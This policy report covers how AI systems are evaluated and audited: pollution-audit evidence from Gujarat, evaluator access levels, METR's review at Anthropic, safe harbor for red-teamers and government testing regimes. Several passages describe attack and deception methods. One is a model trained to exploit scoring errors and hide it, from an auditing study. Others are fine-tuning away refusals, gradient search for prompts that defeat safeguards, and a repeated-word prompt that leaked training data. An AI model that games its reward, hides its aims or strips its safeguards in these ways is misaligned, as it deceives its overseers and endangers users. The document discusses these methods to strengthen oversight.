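Small deployers often have too little data as well as too few staff. Suppose 40 patients a year develop sepsis at a small hospital, and its model detects 24 of them. The measured rate is 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be between 45 and 75 per cent. If a tenth of those patients belong to a minority group, the hospital has four cases from which to judge whether the model works for them. The hospital needs other hospitals' results to solve this, so hiring a statistician wouldn't be enough.

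A shared testing laboratory could combine them. The 2026 sepsis study shows this is feasible, because the four health systems ran the same analysis on their own records and pooled the results without exchanging patient data. A hospital association could do the same for members that have no researchers. The association would have to group similar hospitals when reporting results, because an average of Michigan and MetroHealth would not accurately describe either one. GovTech took a similar step after its pilot when it started work on Litmus, a central platform that gives its product teams up-to-date tests.

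Vendors could also supply a test kit with the product. The kit would run the model in the background on a hospital's own patients, without showing staff the scores, and report how many cases it caught, how many false alarms it raised and how the results differed between patient groups. This would take the hospital little work, because the vendor already knows how its software stores the data. But the vendor would also choose what counts as a correct prediction, and a poor choice may have helped the first Epic model look better than it was. An outside body should therefore set the definitions.

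New York's experience suggests that deployers may also present a vendor's results as their own. The 18 employers that published audits had only 13 different reports between them, because some had posted the same one as their vendor. The city lets employers pool their data for an audit, but each has to contribute its own, so no two reports should be identical. A hospital could do the same with a test kit by filing the vendor's sample results.

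A hospital still needs to observe the system in use, even if the vendor supplies a test kit and gives notice of updates. Only the hospital can find out whether its night staff read the alerts, and it can do so without a statistician by following up 50 alerts and recording what happened. A small hospital has little power to demand the kit or the notice, but hospitals that buy together could make both a condition of purchase, and a regulator could require every vendor to provide them.

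## Outside evaluators: who chooses them, who pays them and what they may see

A developer that hires an outside evaluator gets a second opinion, but it can also pass its conflict of interest on to the evaluator. The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again, and other developers can see how it treated this one. This matters even if every evaluator is honest. If ten firms use ten different methods, and three of those methods would class a model as dangerous, the developer can hire one of the other seven.

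The best evidence on how to weaken this incentive comes from factories in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

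In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the third-party pollution audits they studied unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

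The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
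3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

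Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the re-check showed it was over. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more accurately under the new one. So the new system changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

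Average pollution from plants in the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical gap between a reading and the average. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, made the largest cuts.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also explain why the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee, skip the measurements and accept a bribe as well.

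### What carries over to AI

AI developers have similar incentives to the plants, and can also look for a lenient evaluator. Two of the remedies don't depend on what the evaluator measures, so developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose who tests which model.

Re-checking is harder to apply to AI. Two laboratories that measure the sulphur dioxide in one chimney should get similar numbers, and the law states the limit. But two competent teams that test whether a model can break into a network may get different scores because one tried harder to bring out the model's abilities. The gap would not show that either team had misreported. Paying evaluators more for matching the re-check might also teach them to imitate the re-checker's usual method when a different one would find more.

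A second team can still check parts of the work. It can rerun a fixed set of questions with the same settings, or read a sample of the model's answers to see whether the first team scored them correctly. Another option is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer randomly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the report mentions the change.

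AI researchers have tried something similar. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights or training data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result, but the method lets people grade evaluators without first agreeing on how dangerous a real model is.

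Gujarat also had a much larger market for auditors than frontier AI has for evaluators. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part in the experiment or worked for plants in the comparison group. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so a random draw might repeatedly pick the same one, or pick one whose staff recently worked for the developer.

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants in the experiment cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Honest reports about an AI model would have less effect if nobody who read them had the power to act.

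### What an evaluator is allowed to see

Outside evaluators need enough access to a system to reach accurate findings, as well as the freedom to report them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that most outside audits of leading models relied on black-box access, the least informative kind, in which an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. They also described "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company trained, tested and deployed the model.

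| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Faults that appear in ordinary or hostile use |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further | Whether a customer or thief could strip out the safeguards, and what the model can do without them |
| White-box | Study the weights and the signals inside the model as it runs | Weaknesses that trial and error would miss, and signs of something the answers conceal |
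| Documents and data | Read training data, code, logs and internal test results | Causes of faults, and tests the company ran but did not publish |
| Staff | Interview employees and ask follow-up questions | How the company uses its own models, and whether it follows its written procedures |

If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester can fine-tune it to stop refusing and then see whether it has the ability to help. A tester who has the weights can also calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the answer, which makes it much faster to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a use of white-box access, but a developer can offer it without handing over the weights.

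Wider access creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator can reduce the risk by sending its test programs to the developer, which runs them on its own computers and returns the results, or by working on the developer's premises.

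METR's access has grown quickly. Anthropic provided both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

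### METR inside Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access for its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the company controlled what the public could read. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

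Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The team therefore had far more information about the unreleased models than a black-box tester would. Unlike such a tester, however, it could not try the models itself, and it had not asked to.

The access let METR compare the company's public statements with its private ones. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using numbers that appeared only in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less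 than two".

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. A combined score from many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted, so readers can follow only part of the reasoning.

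Under the terms, METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on that material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

Company control had mattered much less in the spring. METR's report on the four-company pilot states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since evidence about how, and how fast, a company improves its models is valuable to competitors. Publication rights of this kind therefore restrict an evaluator most on commercially sensitive questions, including some that matter a great deal to the public.

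Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, later asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the redacted material could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

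Byrne's request separates publishing the evidence from showing it to a few people bound to secrecy, which Anthropic had treated as a single decision. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish but a weaker reason to refuse these readers, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely. An evaluator's contract could name such readers in advance, so that the company would not have to decide each request after seeing the findings.

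Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement fails at a more basic level because METR has too few staff, is socially close to the people it examines, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave.

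METR's record is some evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. It has said publicly that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, three METR researchers found the evidence on misalignment in a later report inadequate. METR agreed both times that the risk was low. It was thus willing to criticise a company that controlled its access, at a time when that company tolerated criticism, but it is still unclear what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

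Refusing fees doesn't remove that dependence. METR says on its website that several AI companies have given it access and free model use, and an evaluator of frontier models can do little without such support. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The other evaluators it has named include Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. A large firm can survive losing one partner, but it would still have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing that partner.

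As a different safeguard, Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and a developer would find it harder to benefit from hiring a friendly evaluator. METR's report on its investigation of an OpenAI incident was written with this aim and included an appendix on methods, but it left out the prompts and code, so readers could not check some of the work. The proposal is also least helpful where companies have the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy, as in the November assessment.

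### Who should build the tests

An evaluator that controls its own conclusions may still use a test that someone else designed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways for a government to get tests built. An AI safety institute can build them itself, which is independent and secure but expensive. It can build them jointly with hired experts, which brings in rare skills but takes more coordination. Public bodies, foundations or AI companies can fund outside groups to work independently, which encourages experimentation but makes quality harder to control. Finally, AI companies can build the tests themselves, cheaply and with great expertise, but they have an interest in favourable results.

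The memo proposes eight numbered criteria for choosing among these approaches, though its abstract gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: what specialist knowledge a test needs, whether any of that knowledge is secret, how urgent the test is, and how strong an incentive the test's builder has to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the builder needs, what the work costs, what technical skill it requires, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

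A government would apply these in two steps. It would first rule out anyone who lacks the knowledge, clearance, money or access to build the test. It would then ask which of the rest could produce a good test soonest and which are independent enough for the size of the risk. If the most capable party has a conflict of interest, the government would also ask whether it could detect a bad test and how quickly.

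Thurnherr and colleagues describe two tests for biological weapons risk. The first checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. The second checks whether a model helps people by explaining information that is already public. It uses a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help.

| | Instructions for an advanced weapon | Help with public information |
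|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | Needed | Hardly any |
| Specialist skill | High | High |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary use is enough |
| Possible harm | Very large | Very large |
| Who should build it | A safety institute or similar public body | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies under a legal duty |

In the first case, secrecy and access decide the choice, because few private groups could lawfully hold the information. In the second, several parties could do the work. Nobody is sure which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker, so it makes sense to fund several groups that may try different tasks. The memo assumes that such studies are fairly cheap. That may be true of a written exercise, but a trial that puts novices in a real laboratory for weeks would cost far more, and fewer groups could run it.

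The criteria can also conflict. The developer can often build an urgent test fastest but is the least independent party, and the memo gives no weights for resolving such conflicts. Thurnherr and colleagues do not offer their framework as a precise algorithm. Several of them worked for organisations with a stake in the answer, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, which build such tests, and the British safety institute.

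They also suggest that a public body could negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf, so that the evaluator depends less on contracts with the companies it tests. This is close to the Gujarat design.

### Researchers with no contract

Academics, journalists and hobbyists also find faults in AI systems, and no developer chooses or pays them. They usually have only black-box access, and often lack permission for the tests they want to run. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that companies' terms of service prohibit much of what safety research requires, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who does this risks losing their account or being sued. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but chose the participants themselves.

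"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two promises. The first is a legal promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow reasonable rules on reporting what they find. The second is a technical promise not to suspend those people's accounts for that work. Since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal against suspensions.

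A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens after someone finds a flaw. In 2023 researchers had discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Software security has established practices for reporting flaws, but AI had few. The paper recommends a standard reporting form, company programmes that accept reports on a broad range of problems and protect those who send them, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher may not know whom to tell.

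Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for methods that defeat its safeguards across many topics, and in July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt to protect AI research.

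The reward programmes are narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's was invitation-only at first. OpenAI selected its participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so it again decided who could test its systems and what they could reveal. Such secrecy is easier to defend for a working method of getting weapons advice from a chatbot than for evidence that a chatbot treats some groups of users worse than others.

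US copyright law restricts the breaking of digital locks and has given researchers little help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, largely because the obstacles came from companies' account rules rather than the restriction on breaking locks. Companies therefore largely decide whether to allow such research, unless a legislature protects it by law.

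### Accrediting evaluators and making them liable

Customers have trouble telling good evaluators from bad ones. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* collects proposals for fixing this with measures borrowed from financial auditing: a code of independence, agreed standards of practice, accreditation for firms and individuals, and clear rules on liability. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would start with accreditation because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

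Accreditation can be weak or strong. In the weak form, a public body endorses evaluators that meet its standards, but others may still offer the service. Thurnherr and colleagues prefer this form because it doesn't reduce the number of evaluators. In the strong form, evaluators need a licence to do certain work. Licensing gives the public body more power, since an evaluator that loses its licence goes out of business, but it could exclude the independent researchers who found many of the known faults in AI systems.

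Gujarat's experience is a reason for caution about both forms. Its auditors had to renew their certificates and could lose them for false reporting, yet more than a quarter of audits under the old system contained a false pass. The United States took a similar approach to accounting after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. A 2002 law created a board to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine those auditors, but companies still chose and paid them. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

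Accreditation also requires standards to judge evaluators against. Brown told Fathom that no hard standards define sufficient testing, and Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds evaluation tools, works out with every client what a good result would be. A board that accredited evaluators now could check their qualifications and financial ties, but it would struggle to determine whether their methods detect dangerous models. Testing those methods on models with deliberately planted faults could provide some of the evidence.

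Liability would give evaluators a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on a regulator noticing their mistakes. If a firm certified a hiring tool as fair without running the tests it described, rejected applicants or the employer could sue it. But it is hard to decide how far liability should extend. An evaluator that had to pay for every harm a model caused after passing a test would need to charge very high fees, or would refuse the riskiest models, which most need testing. Fathom reports that uncertainty about liability already discourages firms from entering the field, and Brown wants insurance designed for it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that safety institutes might temporarily take on the liability, which would bring in more evaluators but weaken the penalty for careless work. A narrower rule could make evaluators liable for false statements and for skipping tests that a competent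 firm would have run, but not for faults that nobody knew how to find.

Critics of these schemes also worry about cost and capture. A large consulting firm can afford insurance, accreditation fees and secure offices more easily than a university group can. If the large firms then supplied most of the accreditation board's experts, they could write standards that suited their own methods. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Thurnherr and colleagues note that few people can design good tests for biological risks, and a board would need some of those people to judge the others.

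Many who promote accreditation would benefit from it. Fathom campaigns for independent assurance, and the three experts it quotes at length all work for companies that sell evaluation or compliance services. Companies that sell audits have a reason to favour rules that require more of them, and less reason to favour a central fund that would set their fees and choose their clients. The experts' practical knowledge is still valuable, and they are frank about the field's weaknesses. Chowdhury says that being a purely independent evaluator "is nearly impossible" at present.

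## Governments as testers and as judges of tests

An outside evaluator works with whatever access a developer grants, and the developer may ignore what it finds. A government can change both by law. It can take on any or all of three jobs in evaluation: writing the tests, running them, and judging evidence that other people collect. In Great Britain a single agency sets the driving test, employs the examiners and decides who passes. The same agency writes the rules for the yearly roadworthiness test, but private garages examine the cars and decide which ones pass. Medicines regulators leave the testing to companies and decide whether to approve the drug.

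### Judging trials that companies run

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely tests a new drug itself. The company that wants to sell the drug, known as the sponsor, designs the trials and pays for them. The FDA is involved throughout:

1. Before anyone takes the experimental drug, the sponsor sends the FDA its plan, and the agency has 30 days to stop it.
2. The sponsor enters most later trials in a public register by the time the first patients join, so it can't quietly drop a trial that goes badly.
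3. After the trials, the sponsor hands over the records of individual patients as well as its own summary.
4. FDA statisticians redo the main calculations, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that treated the patients.
5. The FDA approves the drug, refuses it or asks for more evidence. The sponsor may not sell the drug in the meantime.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals had published. According to the journals, 94 per cent of the trials had favourable results, but the FDA's own analysis put the figure at 51 per cent. The companies had run all of these trials, and the FDA corrected much of the bias by seeing all the results, without running any trials itself. A reader of a developer's system card, like a reader of those journals, sees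 what the company chose to publish.

AI would be harder to regulate this way. Psychiatrists have standard scales for measuring depression, and the FDA can settle in advance how much improvement counts. Many dangerous abilities of AI models have no such scale. An FDA review usually takes most of a year, during which the drug stays the same, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. A regulator that only reads a developer's records may also conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test was too weak to reveal it, so the regulator needs some testers of its own.

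### Who audits in other high-risk industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes to work out when a government should do the testing itself. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

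The researchers rated each industry as low, medium or high on several factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- **Risk uncertainty:** how poorly people understand the risks, judged by the length of the technical standards and how many were still being drafted.
- **Harm to outsiders:** how badly an accident could hurt people who had no part in the business.
- **Verification cost:** how much work it takes to check a company's claims. Inspecting a plant costs more than checking a calculation.
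- **Sensitivity of information:** how much damage a leak from the audit could do.

They also considered market concentration, the rarity of the skills an auditor needs, and public attention. Government bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. For nuclear cybersecurity, public officials help collect the evidence and then judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do both, and the government checks only the auditors. Radio devices are numerous and varied, and a faulty one does comparatively little harm.

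From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the claims expensive to check or the information sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
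3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they conclude that government staff should take part directly when tests for critical risks require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could check a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests through the ordinary interface.

They also estimated how many people a public body would need, by scaling the audit staff in other industries to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion.

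| Regime | Average score on the factors (1 = low, 3 = high) | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
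| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 | | |

If AI is as critical as nuclear power or aviation, a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of audit staff. Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. In aviation and medical devices, 70 to 90 per cent of the public audit staff are technical specialists.

These figures are rough, as the paper acknowledges. Scaling 40 nuclear inspectors by revenue gives at least 1,250 staff, and the method implies that an AI industry four times as large needs four times the staff even if it releases no more models. The criticality score for AI is also very uncertain, ranging from slightly above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore follow the same three steps and reach different answers.

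More fundamentally, the study describes who audits but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions of the industry. If several industries had made the same mistake, following the comparison would mean repeating it. Aviation gives reason for concern, because Stein and colleagues count it among the regimes in which public bodies are heavily involved at every step, yet the regulator missed a fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX.

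### What the aviation regulator left to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before anyone can fly passengers in it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the unit that did this. Boeing selected and paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA engineers responsible for assessing it didn't get a full account of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

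A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA. A year later, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

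Congress changed the rules for delegating certification work to manufacturers in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on certain critical features. In 2019 the agency had already taken back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX. It let Boeing resume some of that work only in September 2025, in alternate weeks.

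Boeing's case differs from the medicines model because the company helped to judge the evidence as well as collect it, and because the FAA did not see all of it. The FAA may not have been wrong to delegate, since it had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while fatal airline crashes became rare, and it could never have hired enough engineers to check every part. But it depended on Boeing to tell it which parts were new and dangerous. An AI regulator that let developers classify their own models as low-risk would have the same weakness, especially if a developer made a model more capable after the first assessment.

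### AI safety institutes have skills but no powers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, write and run tests. Neither can demand access to a model or block its release. In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and by December it had tested more than 30 models. The American body has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Both have produced a good deal of work, but they have far fewer staff than Stein and colleagues estimate would be needed if AI is as critical as aviation.

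Without legal powers, the institutes depend on developers' cooperation. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, after OpenAI, Google and others had agreed to do so.

The British institute also depends on the American government. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this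 was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The security argument has some force, because if a model can find weaknesses in American power stations, the operators have good reason to want time to fix them before more people use it. But the argument is weaker for delaying a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons than for delaying access to its hacking abilities. The reported reversal in October restored the institute's position, but Washington could make the same request about the next model.

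### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, gave the American government a larger role through classified tests of hacking ability. When a developer takes part, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether its model crosses a classified threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The government asks for 30 days of early access only if the model crosses that threshold. The "trusted partners" that receive the model next include firms that run critical infrastructure, which can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

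The government keeps the questions secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, and developers can't predict whether their models will cross it.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a remedy for the NSA director's double role as author and judge of the standard. The tests would stay classified, but research centres that the government funds and does not run, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on fees from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.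 Liu also proposed that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since none exist at present.

This would solve only part of the problem. The research centres would have no financial reason to please a developer, but the Defense Department funds much of their work, and the NSA belongs to that department. They could catch a technical error more easily than challenge their main customer's policies.

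An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the detailed framework for the order but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the test metrics or the start date either. The legal group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) considered this a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

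Since then the administration has asked companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 9 October the administration's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. On 3 December the task force and the companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor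 model safety’* that further deadlines in January cover control standards and reviews by company boards.

If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement under which Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false readings. The government could avoid this at little cost by assigning the auditors itself.

It is also unclear how voluntary the American system is in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse a request. Informal approval of this kind can stop a dangerous release, but a company has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal, and the public can't find out why a model passed.

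### Examiners inside the companies

A test just before release comes too late to influence how a developer built the model, and it misses the risks of using the model inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company is still building the model. American supervisors already work this way at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Defense Department stations staff in weapons factories.

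The examiners would work from a common hazard scale for AI. Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months, and it would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would resemble the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require particular safeguards at each level. An examiner could then check whether a model had the safeguards its level required, without deciding from scratch what was safe enough. The proposal does not specify whether an examiner who found a safeguard missing could stop a release.

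A draft bill in the House, the SAFE AI Act, does include that power. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use or release, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

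Examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a design that reduces this danger. In a scenario ARI wrote about an imaginary developer, resident examiners follow a model for months as the company builds it. Forty-five days before the company starts using the model internally, a separate team arrives from a national laboratory. Each of its specialists tests for one kind of risk at every developer, so they can notice if one company's safeguards are weaker than the rest. The visitors would know the company less well than the resident examiners do, but would have less reason to protect its reputation.

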